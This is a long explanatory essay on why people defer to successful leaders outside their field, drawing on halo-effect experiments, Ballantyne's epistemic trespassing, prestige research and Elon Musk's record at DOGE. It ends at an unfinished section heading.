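# Treating a leader as a genius in every field: deference, silence and dependence on one person

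## What does it mean to treat a leader as a genius in every field?

Some leaders succeed at one thing and then find that people want their judgement on everything else. Psychologists, philosophers and management researchers have each studied parts of this pattern, mostly under separate names. Elon Musk, who made his name with the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, is probably its best-known living example. In January 2025 US President Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending, and Musk led it at first (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 Musk was also asked to advise the government on the future of warfare (Washenko, 2026). He had some connection to warfare through SpaceX, which launches military satellites, but federal budgeting was new to him.

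CNN's *DOGE claims of saving $110 billion are incorrect and unreliable, watchdog says* (2026) compares DOGE's results with the $2 trillion in cuts that Musk promised. By July 2026, DOGE's website claimed $110 billion in savings from contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, then checked the list, and its *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that some of the savings were wrong or lacked evidence. Agencies were already ending 108 of the 264 listed leases before DOGE existed, and a defence contract that DOGE counted as $1.7 billion saved never ended. However, Bolt's *DOGE Fell Short of Its Big Promises* (2026) counts a 12% cut in the federal workforce as a major success.

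None of this settles whether it was sensible to ask Musk. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, and Musk was also a political ally of the President, so admiration need not explain the appointment. The promise is more revealing than the outcome. By GAO's figures, federal agencies committed a little over $2 trillion to contracts, grants and leases in fiscal year 2025, so Musk was promising a cut about as large as all of that spending. Anyone could have made this comparison. People who skipped it and accepted the number because Musk had landed rockets were treating him as a genius in every field.

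People treat a leader as a genius in every field when they trust the leader's views in one domain more than a record of success in another supports, and defer to the leader as a result. A domain is a field of questions with its own evidence and skills, such as rocket engineering or epidemiology. To defer is to adopt a view because the leader holds it and not because one has weighed the reasons. Giving the leader's record a little weight is not a mistake, since ability in one domain is often some evidence of ability in another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term epistemic trespassing for experts passing judgement outside their own field. An expert can do that without anybody taking notice, whereas the pattern described here requires other people to defer.

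### The halo effect

Some people trust a leader's judgment on budgets because they trust it on rockets. Psychology's oldest explanation for this is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality leads people to rate a person's other, unrelated qualities more highly. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying how army officers rated their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character.

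Thorndike's evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At +1 they rise together in exact proportion, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at −1 they move in opposite directions. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that in one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at +0.58 with leadership, +0.64 with character and +0.51 with physique. It is hard to believe that a cadet's build tracks his intelligence almost as closely as his ability to lead does. Three other raters produced lower figures, averaging 0.31 for physique with intelligence and 0.39 for physique with leadership, but Thorndike still thought them "too high and too even" to reflect the men themselves.

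That inference depends on a guess about how high the true correlations could be. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that ratings can correlate without any halo effect, since people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. To show that one judgement alters another, a researcher has to change the first judgement while keeping the person being rated the same.

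A Belgian psychology instructor with a marked French accent answered the same questions in two filmed interviews of about seven minutes each. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed the give and take of class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of the two films. They rated how much they would like him as a teacher, on an eight-point scale, and then how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

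Liking averaged 5.48 among students who saw the warm film and 3.18 among those who saw the cold one. The other ratings followed. Most of the warm group found his looks appealing, and most of the cold group found the same looks irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, while the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it. Perhaps he smiled more in the warm film? To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in the two. (A silent film is no check on the accent, so that result is a little less secure.)

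The size of the effect can be expressed in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from their average, and where scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within that distance. The paper's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.45 points for liking, if the two groups were equal in size. The change of film therefore moved liking by about 1.6 standard deviations. It moved ratings of his looks by almost 0.9 and ratings of his accent by about 0.7, which are large shifts for qualities that the students could see and hear for themselves.

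The students did not notice that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings. When the researchers asked some of them whether it had, most said no. They asked others the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold film said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of those traits. So asking employees or investors whether a leader's fame sways them is a poor test of whether it does.

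It is less certain how far this carries over to admired leaders. The experiment showed that a person's warmth affects how people judge that person's looks, but it did not test whether success affects how they judge expertise. *She just doesn’t look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes a study that comes somewhat closer, in which students judged a guest lecturer to be taller when he was introduced as having high academic status than when he was introduced as having low status. But students lose nothing by misjudging height, whereas a board that takes bad advice may lose money, and people with something at stake may judge more carefully. The experiments establish that halo effects exist and that people don't notice their own, but not how strongly a company's success affects judgments of the person who runs it.

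### How much halo is too much

A halo is an error only if it exceeds what the evidence supports, and regression to the mean can help estimate how much the evidence supports. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because luck helped produce the extreme one. Suppose a thousand people take a test, and the ten best take a similar test a week later. Those ten were skilled, but most of them were also lucky on the day, and only the skill carries over to the second test. As a group they will do well again, though less well than before. In the simplest model, the expected second score, measured in standard deviations from the average, is the first score multiplied by the correlation between the tests. With a correlation of 0.5, people who scored two standard deviations above average on the first test will on average score one above it on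 the second.

The same arithmetic applies to two different skills. Suppose that skill at running an engineering company and skill at judging public policy correlate at 0.3, a number invented for illustration. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average at the first skill. For a leader at that threshold, the best estimate of the second skill is 0.9 standard deviations above average, or better than about 82 people in 100. That leader's views on policy are well worth hearing, but this is far less exceptional than one in 740, and the comparison is with the general population, not with people who have spent a career on policy. Treating the leader as a genius in both fields assumes a correlation close to 1.

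### Helen Lewis and the word "genius"

In *The Genius Myth* (2025), the journalist Helen Lewis examines how the stories behind public reputations for genius form. She argues in a Science Friday radio interview, *What The Label Of ‘Genius’ Tells Us About Our Society* (2025), that people call someone a genius when that person's life works as a kind of parable, and that ability alone is not enough. For example, Stephen Hawking became a celebrity while physicists with comparable achievements, such as Roger Penrose, did not.

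According to Lewis, the genius label excuses bad behaviour and hides the work of collaborators. Cohort 21's *Book Review* quotes a passage from the book's opening pages in which otherwise inexcusable behaviours "are forgiven when they are the price of greatness". Thomas Edison holds the American patent for the electric lamp, but *The Messy Reality Behind Thomas Edison’s ‘Genius’*, an extract from Lewis's book, traces a longer history. Humphry Davy demonstrated the principle in London between 1802 and 1809, and Joseph Swan had a working prototype by 1860. In October 1879 Charles Batchelor, at Edison's laboratory, made the bulb with a carbonised thread that glowed for more than forty hours. Lewis thinks the legend of the lone inventor also obscured Edison's own talent for managing complex systems, and that the metered power grid was his most underrated innovation.

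Edison's later life shows how a reputation for genius can spread to other fields. As he produced fewer inventions, he gave more interviews, and newspapers printed his opinions on women, Turks and the existence of the soul. In the Science Friday interview, Lewis calls someone in this role a "360-degree wise man". Lewis also describes Musk at DOGE as a model case, in which people who were very good at coding mistook government for a coding problem. In Lewis's view, what happened at DOGE does not diminish what Musk achieved at Tesla or SpaceX.

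The most damaging criticism of the book is that Lewis handpicked cases to fit the thesis. First Things' *Finest Pieces of Plastic*, a review by a writer on classical music, makes this complaint and offers the composer Joseph Haydn as a counterexample. Haydn was famous across Europe during his lifetime, wrote much of his best music late in life, credited God for his talent and was known for his modesty. Lewis calls such people the "Austen Problem", but the reviewer thinks he avoids dealing with them. The criticism is right, but handpicked cases can still show that something happens and suggest how. Measuring how often it happens takes a sample drawn without regard to how the stories ended. Lewis's book is best read as a source of good hypotheses.

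Some psychologists object to calling genius a myth. Dean Keith Simonton, who has studied eminent people statistically for half a century, replied to Lewis in an exchange that Gardner (2026) reproduces in *The Genius Problem*. Simonton, who had not read Lewis's book, defines a genius as someone who makes original, exemplary and lasting contributions to demanding and culturally valued domains of achievement. Geniuses plainly exist by that definition. But it ties genius to particular domains, so it gives no reason to ask a great chemist about tax policy.

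### Neighbouring ideas

A patient who defers to a surgeon about an operation usually has good reason, because the surgeon has a record in surgery and other surgeons can check the work. Treating the surgeon as a genius in every field begins when the patient also asks them where to invest a pension and acts on the answer.

Charisma is the power to inspire devotion through presence, manner and a sense of mission. It can move a crowd that knows nothing of the speaker's achievements. A dull speaker may have no charisma, but people may still listen eagerly to their views on education or war because of their extraordinary business record.

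In a state-run personality cult, officials order portraits of the leader and police punish people who joke about the leader, so public praise reveals little about what anyone believes. Admired founders mostly have prestige, which is respect and attention that people freely give to those who succeed. Inside a company, freely given respect is harder to distinguish from forced praise, because the founder whom employees admire can also fire them.

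In founder's syndrome, the founder of a company or charity keeps outsized control after the organisation has outgrown its early days, often deciding alone, filling the board with friends and leaving no succession plan. This can happen even when the staff think the founder is mediocre. A leader can also be treated as a genius in every field without having that kind of control, as can happen with a hired chief executive. The two conditions often occur together, and it is easy to blame one for damage caused by the other.

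### The chain of claims

People who worry about leaders of this kind usually have a whole sequence in mind, even if they state only its ending:

1. People credit an organisation's success to one person.
2. The credit spreads to fields in which that person has no record.
3. Others defer to the leader and keep their doubts to themselves.
4. The leader grows surer of their own judgement.
5. Errors go uncorrected.
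6. The organisation becomes fragile, because too much hangs on one person.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. The leader may deserve the credit. Colleagues may admire a founder's engineering and ignore the same founder's politics, or defer in public and argue hard in private. Praise may not make a leader more confident. A regulator, a court or a falling share price may force a company to correct an error that nobody inside dared to mention, and a company with able deputies may survive the loss of its leader.

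If each of the six links in the sequence held in four cases out of five, given the links before it, the whole sequence would occur in only about a quarter of cases (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). So a critic can be right that each link usually holds and still be wrong about most leaders. The later harms also have other causes. A company may depend dangerously on one person because that person really is irreplaceable, without any halo effect or silence among the staff. Teaching the staff to speak up would do little to help such a company.

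## Does success in one field justify trust in another?

People who trust a rocket builder's judgment on budgets may be influenced by the halo effect, but their trust can still be partly justified. How justified it is depends on how closely the two abilities are linked and on who else they could ask.

### A star against a specialist

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is four standard deviations above average at running an engineering company, as about one person in 30,000 is, and that this ability correlates at 0.4 with judgement about public spending. Given regression to the mean, we would expect the leader's judgement about public spending to be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations above average, or better than that of about 95 people in 100.

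Leaders who are equally good at engineering will not all judge spending equally well. If both abilities follow bell curves, these leaders' standings in judging spending would spread around 1.6 with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two abilities. That is about 0.92 here, so roughly two thirds of them would stand between 0.7 and 2.5.

We can further assume a specialist who stands 2.5 standard deviations above average on public spending, a level that about one person in 160 reaches. A leader has to exceed the expected standing by 0.9 standard deviations to match this specialist, and only about 16% of such leaders do. A president choosing between the two as advisers would therefore do better with the specialist about 84% of the time. But if the only alternative is a stranger picked at random, the leader is the better choice about 88% of the time.

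The answer changes a lot with the correlation:

| Correlation between the two fields | Leader's expected standing | Chance that the leader beats the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 88% |

The leader becomes the better choice once the correlation passes 0.625. Two sensible people can therefore disagree about whether to trust a successful outsider just because they assume different correlations.

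The true figure is probably on the low side for demanding professions. A correlation measured across the whole population mostly reflects differences among people with no training in either field. A specialist's standing comes largely from years of study, and the leader spent those years on something else. The example also treats the leader's engineering ability as known, but people can see only the company's success, which depends partly on luck.

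### Ballantyne's argument against trespassing

The correlation combines talent and knowledge, but only talent transfers easily to another field. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, counts someone as an expert in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert who moves to another field may lack either or both.

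Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later asserted that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, concluded that the doses did not have these effects, and dismissed him as a crackpot. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign and made fortunes. (Other laureates have held odd beliefs too, though a list of them would not show how common this is.)

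Pauling's chemistry was not irrelevant, since vitamin C is a molecule and he knew a great deal about molecules. But whether it cures a cold also depends on what happens to patients, and finding that out takes clinical trials and skill in reading them. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. The argument about such questions runs as follows:

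1. An expert in one field accepts an answer to a question that also belongs to a second field.
2. The second field has relevant evidence or skills that the expert lacks.
3. So the expert has reached the answer without some of the things that bear on it.
4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to reach an answer.
5. An expert who realises this therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless some special defence applies.

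The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who has a fairly reliable five-minute test for an engine fault and another test that takes hours. The mechanic can sensibly run only the short test, because missing evidence is a problem only when the evidence in hand is not enough. Ballantyne replies that experts who know a question is hybridized have reason to doubt that their own field's resources are enough. This reply seems right for vitamin C, but it is weaker where a question touches two fields and depends almost entirely on one. Ballantyne also leaves open how far confidence should drop, so the argument does not establish whether an expert who is 90% sure should become 80% sure or 50% sure.

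An expert might offer three defences for judging questions in another field. First, the other field may have nothing relevant to contribute, which is how Ballantyne justifies ignoring astrologers, but it usually takes real study to learn that a field is worthless. Second, the expert's own evidence may settle the question, but then it is odd that informed people still argue about it. Third, the expert's skills may carry over to the new field. Admirers of successful leaders mostly rely on this third defence when they say that someone who thinks clearly about engineering will think clearly about anything.

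People can apply what they have learned to a nearly identical task, but they often fail when the task changes more. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. But Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure.

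An experiment by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg comes closer to the case of a successful leader. Wineburg gave professional historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the start of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best. Historians of other places and periods did worse than the specialists but much better than the students, as one would expect if skill partly carries over.

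Ballantyne concludes that experts can rarely know that their skills have carried over until they have a track record in the new field. If a classical pianist claimed to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, we would naturally ask to hear them play. Even if all of an expert's skill did carry over, they would still lack the new field's evidence. But schoolchildren and puzzle solvers differ greatly from chief executives, whose skill at choosing staff or spotting a weak plan may transfer better than the solution to a puzzle does.

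Ballantyne's argument is about experts who trespass on other fields, but it also applies to their followers. If Pauling had reason to be less sure about vitamin C, so did everyone who took it because he was sure. Ballantyne says experts may investigate whatever they like, but should hold back confident opinions until someone from the other field has tested them. For an admired leader, that means getting a specialist's verdict before anyone acts on the leader's idea.

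### Replies from Watson and Smith

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson agrees that overreach like Pauling's does harm, but thinks experts are right to cross into other fields more often than Ballantyne allows. On Watson's reading, Ballantyne treats fields as separate territories and any outsider as suspect. Watson thinks the boundaries are often less clear, because many fields overlap and some sit entirely inside others.

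Suppose a haematologist is in charge of a patient's care, and an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist rejects the recommendation because a transplant requires good nutrition and this patient cannot get enough food. The haematologist is right to do so, despite knowing less about cancer than the oncologist.

Watson thinks experts have authority in another field only where it overlaps with their own. Hospital lawyers can speak with authority about the criteria for declaring brain death, because they help draft the policies that contain them, but not about how to set a ventilator. Watson accepts that suspicion should grow as the connection between two fields weakens. A useful test for leaders is therefore what their own work has required them to learn about the question. The head of a car company has had to learn about batteries and factory regulation, but not about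 epidemics. Watson's reply therefore defends leaders mainly when they speak about matters close to their work.

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who has the right to draw the boundaries between fields. Smith points out that communities of experts mostly certify their own members, so a group can occupy a field without having the expertise it claims. Smith calls this epistemic squatting, and accuses string theorists of it for repeatedly promising that experiments would be able to test their theory. Smith makes the same accusation against a school of macroeconomists whose models, in Smith's view, bore little resemblance to reality. In both cases, critics from neighbouring fields had to take their complaints to the public before much changed.

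Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. Outsiders have ideas that insiders miss. Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. Outsiders also force insiders to improve, as Smith believes Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And they are under less pressure to agree. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against the guidance of the main health agencies, which later changed their position. Smith concedes that other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense about the virus and vaccines.

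Smith picked out Silver and Tufekci after they had succeeded, so their stories cannot show how often outsiders are right. The study of roofers and skaters does not have that problem, but a novel idea can still be bad. The examples do support listening to outsiders. Silver published forecasts that anyone could compare with the results, and Tufekci gave arguments that the agencies could examine, so people could judge their claims without deferring to them.

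### Why prestige spreads beyond its field

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an influential theory of prestige, summarised in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020). According to the theory, learners gain by copying the most skilled people, and offer them respect and favours to get close enough to learn. Other people can see this respect, which saves them the work of judging skill for themselves. A newcomer who cannot tell a good hunter from a lucky one can copy the hunter whom everybody else admires.

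The theory also explains why a person's influence might spread beyond the field they succeeded in. Someone who copies a great hunter can't easily tell whether the hunter's success comes from arrows, patience or diet. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured copying successful people broadly, including their opinions. Some of this copying is useful because habits such as emotional control help in many activities. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, quote Henrich and Gil-White's conclusion that prestigious people are "influential even beyond their domain of expertise". However, Henrich and Gil-White also say that somebody who doesn't care about grass hockey may give a star player no special deference, and the theory doesn't predict how far prestige will spread.

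Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested whether seeing people watch an adult in one activity leads children of three and four to copy that adult in others. In the first experiment, 23 children watched a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways, while two bystanders looked at only one of the adults for ten seconds. The children also saw the adults make different choices, such as which drink to take or how to use a new object, and then chose for themselves. The odds that a child would follow an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had looked at that adult.

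The second experiment, with 48 children, varied what the adults were doing while the bystanders watched. If the bystanders had watched an adult use objects, children tended to copy how she used other objects but not what she ate. The reverse held if the bystanders had watched her eat and drink. Children followed the watched adult 69% of the time in the same kind of activity and 52% of the time in the other kind, which is about chance. They did this without much awareness, as only 12 of the 48 could correctly say afterwards whom the bystanders had watched.

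Even very young children seem to limit prestige to the field in which a person earned it, but the evidence is thin. In the first experiment, the bystanders had watched an adult play with a toy, yet children still tended to follow her choices of food and drink. Brand, Heap and colleagues mention a larger study in which children were no more likely to copy irrelevant actions from a prestigious adult than from another adult.

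The best evidence on adults is the 2021 experiment by Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, an online quiz that 397 people started and 332 finished. Players took part in groups of up to ten and received $10 each, plus $20 if they scored over 85%. The quiz had 100 two-choice questions, 25 each on geography, art history, recognising languages and estimating weights. On each question, players had 15 seconds to either answer or choose to use another player's answer.

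For the first 60 questions, players who asked someone else could see how well the others had scored on the current topic. They nearly always copied the top scorer. For the last 40 questions the researchers replaced the scores with a choice between two clues. Most of the clues were counts of how often the group had copied each player earlier, on this topic, on another topic or on all four. These counts served as the measure of prestige, and they came from the players' own choices. The researchers did not invent them. Each player faced one of four pairs of clues:

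| First clue | Second clue | Chose the first clue | Questions on which players asked someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic | Times copied on another topic | 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on this topic | Times copied on all topics | 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on all topics | Times copied on another topic | 92% | 14% |
| Times copied on another topic | Random player number | 89% | 7% |

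(The percentages for the first clue are conversions of the estimates from the researchers' statistical model.)

Players strongly preferred prestige from the same topic. When that was unavailable, they preferred prestige from another topic to a random number, but players in that position asked for help on only 7% of questions and otherwise trusted themselves.

Their preference was mostly sensible. Players' scores in the two parts of the quiz correlated at 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic and 0.29 to 0.55 across topics. Yet the overall score from the first part predicted later geography scores better than the first geography score did (0.59 against 0.47), and it was slightly better for languages too. The overall score drew on four times as many questions, so luck affected it less. If anything, these players paid too little attention to general ability, since a long record across many fields can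 be a better guide than a short record in the relevant one.

The correlations between different topics average 0.44, close to the 0.4 assumed for the leader and the specialist. But short quizzes measure knowledge crudely, which lowers the correlations. A standard rough correction is to divide by the average correlation within topics, 0.59, which gives about 0.75. At that value the leader would usually beat the specialist. This figure shouldn't be applied to professions, however, because people don't spend years training for quiz topics such as the weight of household objects. Players who concentrated throughout would also have done better on every topic, which raises the correlations. The quiz shows that general ability can matter a good deal where nobody has much training.

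Two other experiments suggest that people are selective about when they rely on prestige. In the 2020 quiz by Brand, Heap and colleagues, which had 269 participants, people used prestige when it reflected success and they could not see scores. They ignored it when it came from random choices, and preferred the scores when they could see them. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019), Brand and Mesoudi asked 150 members of 30 existing groups in Cornwall to answer quiz questions and then nominate someone to answer bonus questions for their group. The groups tended to nominate their best scorers, although nobody had seen the individual scores, and members' prestige did not predict whom they chose.

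This is evidence against the idea that people will follow a successful person on any subject. But the quizzes made it easy to be selective about whom to follow, because the topics had labels, the players had tried all of them, and nobody was famous. Outside a quiz, it can be hard to tell who the specialists are. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan suggest that someone who knows little about science may see a physicist and a biologist simply as two scientists, and ask the biologist about physics.

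General deference may therefore be a fallback for people who cannot identify a specialist. A voter who doesn't know which budget expert to believe does know that Musk's rockets land. Relying on Musk is then not foolish, because the realistic alternative is roughly to pick at random from a group of experts and impostors. If this is right, telling people to admire leaders less will do little good unless they can also see which specialists have been right before.

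People sometimes believe experts from other fields even when a specialist contradicts them. US law requires expert witnesses to be experts in the relevant field, but *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) describes a Texas trial in which this requirement failed. Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face in 1988, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Saliva does not transmit HIV. The court heard four "experts on HIV", including a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who both testified that a person could catch the virus from spit. A professor who ran a research programme on HIV testified that nobody had ever shown this. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

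The two trespassers' testimony may not have decided the case, because a specialist in infectious diseases had also testified that the risk was low but not zero. Satta thinks jurors can often spot serious trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record, and wants opposing lawyers to expose it in cross-examination. An admired leader's staff seldom see anyone question the leader in this way.

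### Musk and federal spending

Musk's work at DOGE in 2025 is a recent case for testing these arguments. DOGE first set out to balance the budget with the $2 trillion in cuts that Musk had promised, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported its aims. DOGE later lowered this target to $1 trillion and then to $150 billion. It also aimed to shrink the federal workforce, eliminate some small agencies, reform regulation and purchasing, and cut costs with better technology.

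The Cato Institute finds that spending, adjusted for inflation, was about $248 billion higher in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, with no visible change when DOGE started. Agencies also committed more money to contracts, grants and leases, where DOGE looked for much of its savings. GAO puts the total at $2.04 trillion in fiscal year 2025, up from $1.97 trillion the year before, although fiscal year 2025 began almost four months before DOGE did. Spending kept growing after Musk left. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it came to $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, 4% more than a year earlier, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

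DOGE may still have saved some money, since spending might have grown faster without it, but its own accounts do little to show how much. GAO could not verify the method behind 96% of the claimed savings on grants, and the individual lease savings on DOGE's website add up to less than half of the total given there. CNN reports that more than half of the contracts on DOGE's list either had not ended or lacked enough information for GAO to tell whether they had.

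According to the Cato Institute, the federal workforce did shrink by 271,000 jobs, or 9%, between January and November 2025, the largest peacetime cut on record. Most departures were voluntary, and more than 150,000 people took a buyout, according to OPB's *Federal agencies are rehiring workers and spending more after DOGE's push to cut* (2025). Some agencies later brought back hundreds of people.

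Such a large cut saved little because salaries are a small part of federal spending. The Cato Institute had estimated that removing 10% of the workforce would save about $40 billion a year. At that rate, dismissing every federal employee would save about $400 billion, a fifth of the original target. Most of the budget goes to benefit programmes such as pensions and health care, which only Congress can cut.

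This fits Ballantyne's distinction between skills and evidence quite well. Musk had cut staff quickly at companies before, and he did so again at DOGE. But a promise to save $2 trillion depended on knowing where federal money goes and who controls it, which any budget specialist could easily have explained. Musk may also have known all this and named a huge number for effect. In that case the promise was showmanship and is little evidence of how well he judges budgets.

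Defenders mostly point to the smaller federal workforce. The Heritage Foundation's *Trump's Efforts to Cut Federal Government's Size Bearing Fruit* credits DOGE with much of a reduction that took federal employment to its lowest level since 1966. The Washington Examiner's *Trump and DOGE shrank federal workforce and the world did not end* (2026) argues that the cuts did not lead to disaster. For people who want a smaller government for its own sake, the job cuts are a real achievement, whatever happened to spending.

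Critics point to DOGE's false savings and the harm it did through ignorance. Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senators who requested GAO's audit, call DOGE "slapdash and deceptive" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report*. In February 2025 the Department of Energy fired 350 people from the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, an arms control advocate quoted by the think tank Brookings, complained that DOGE's people arrived with "absolutely no knowledge" of what the departments did. Musk himself, quoted by the Cato Institute, called DOGE "a little bit successful" and said he would not do it again.

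None of these verdicts compares Musk with anyone else. No budget specialist did the same job with the same powers, and a specialist might also have failed to cut spending that only Congress controls. Courts were another obstacle. Brookings reports that in May 2025 a federal judge barred the administration from further widespread layoffs. A specialist might have foreseen these obstacles and promised less, though this is a guess.

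Even a fair comparison would not settle how strongly success in business is correlated with judgement about public spending. Suppose someone thinks correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely, then learns for certain that one star did worse than a good specialist would have done. With the leader and specialist from the worked example, this happens 96% of the time if the correlation is 0.2 and 55% of the time if it is 0.6. Learning this should therefore raise the probability that the correlation is 0.2 only from 50% to about 64%. A single clear win for the star would be much stronger evidence, and would raise the probability that it is 0.6 to about 92%. Since nobody knows how a specialist would have done in Musk's place, DOGE's record should change people's estimates less than either of these results would.

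## How much of a success is the leader's own doing?

A company's results depend on its leader, but also on its staff, its industry, the state of the economy, what earlier managers left behind, and luck. People who see high profits or a successful rocket landing usually infer that the leader is able, so they may overrate the leader even in the leader's own field.

### The romance of leadership

In 1985 the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich used the phrase "romance of leadership" for people's habit of crediting or blaming leaders for results that have many causes. Bligh and Schyns, in *The Romance Lives On*, summarise the three experiments behind it. When an organisation's results were extremely good or extremely bad, participants attributed them to the leader more than to subordinates or outside events, even though all three were equally likely causes.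 Meindl thought the belief comforts people because it makes events seem under somebody's control. He complained that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it", but he did not deny that leaders matter.

Two years later Meindl and Ehrlich asked whether crediting a leader also makes the results look better. They gave 111 business students a fact sheet with a company's sales, profits and share prices. One paragraph attributed the company's performance to either its leadership, its employees, the market or changes in regulation. Students whose paragraph credited the leadership rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The romance of leadership* that the choice of paragraph accounted for 12% of the variation in students' ratings of overall performance.

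Hammond and colleagues then tried to reproduce this result. They submitted their design for peer review before collecting data, which keeps researchers from picking whichever analysis looks best afterwards. Their first two studies, with 292 business students and 448 working adults, copied the original as closely as they could. The next two, with 589 and 594 adults, compared only leadership with the market, but added a failing version of the company and a female chief executive. Participants in the last study had to keep the description on screen for at least a minute, and also said whether they would invest in the company, work for it or buy from it.

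None of the four studies reproduced the original result. People rated the successful company far above the failing one, but what the paragraph credited made almost no difference. The one partial exception appeared when the researchers pooled the first two studies. Ratings on a general scale of favourability then averaged 7.38 when the paragraph credited leadership, 7.31 for employees and 6.88 for regulation. Since employees did almost as well as leaders, the gap seems to reflect a low opinion of profits that come from a change in the rules more than a romance with leaders.

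This does not refute the 1985 claim, because people may give a leader too much credit without thinking any better of the results. But other evidence for the claim is mixed. Bligh and Schyns describe a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures, but gave them no more credit for successes. That finding does not help explain why people admire founders. Work by Herrmann and Felfe, cited by Hammond and colleagues, gives the claim more support. People who scored high on a questionnaire about faith in leaders favoured projects whose leader seemed likely to succeed, even after the researchers told them that the outcome did not depend on the leader.

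The studies may also have failed because they used a moderately successful drug company that the researchers had made up, whereas Meindl expected the romance to be strongest when results are extreme. Bligh and Schyns suspect that it is also stronger among people further from the leader, since those who work closely with a leader can see what the leader can't control. They knew of no test of this. If both ideas are right, a world-famous founder should attract far more undeserved credit than the head of an unknown firm described on a fact sheet.

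In *Zombie leadership*, Haslam, Alvesson and Reicher (2024) offer a different reason why stories about heroic leaders persist. They think the stories flatter powerful people, help to sell coaching and magazines, and calm ordinary people's anxieties. It's hard to test a claim about so many people's motives. More usefully, they mention interviews at an investment bank in which many junior staff struggled to say who their leader was.

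### Rosenzweig on judging leaders by their profits

Phil Rosenzweig, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argued in his 2007 book *The Halo Effect* that people often infer a leader's clear vision and a company's strong culture from its profits. An admirer who cites these qualities as well as the profits may therefore not be adding separate evidence. In the late 1990s, when the network equipment maker Cisco was growing fast, journalists praised its chief executive for his vision and the company for its attention to customers. After its share price collapsed, journalists described much the same company as arrogant and careless with customers.

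Rosenzweig draws on an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1975. Small groups used a company's accounts to forecast its sales and earnings. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Members of the "successful" groups remembered their group as more cohesive and better at communicating, even though the feedback had nothing to do with how the groups had worked.

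This is a serious problem for books that use press articles and interviews with managers to explain why great companies succeed. These sources will describe visionary leaders and strong cultures at the top companies whether or not these caused the success. For the same reason, an admirer who cites a leader's profits and then the leader's reputation for vision may be counting the same evidence twice. Vision may well produce profits, but only judgements of a leader's vision made before the profits arrived can help show that it does.

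### Measuring the chief executive's share

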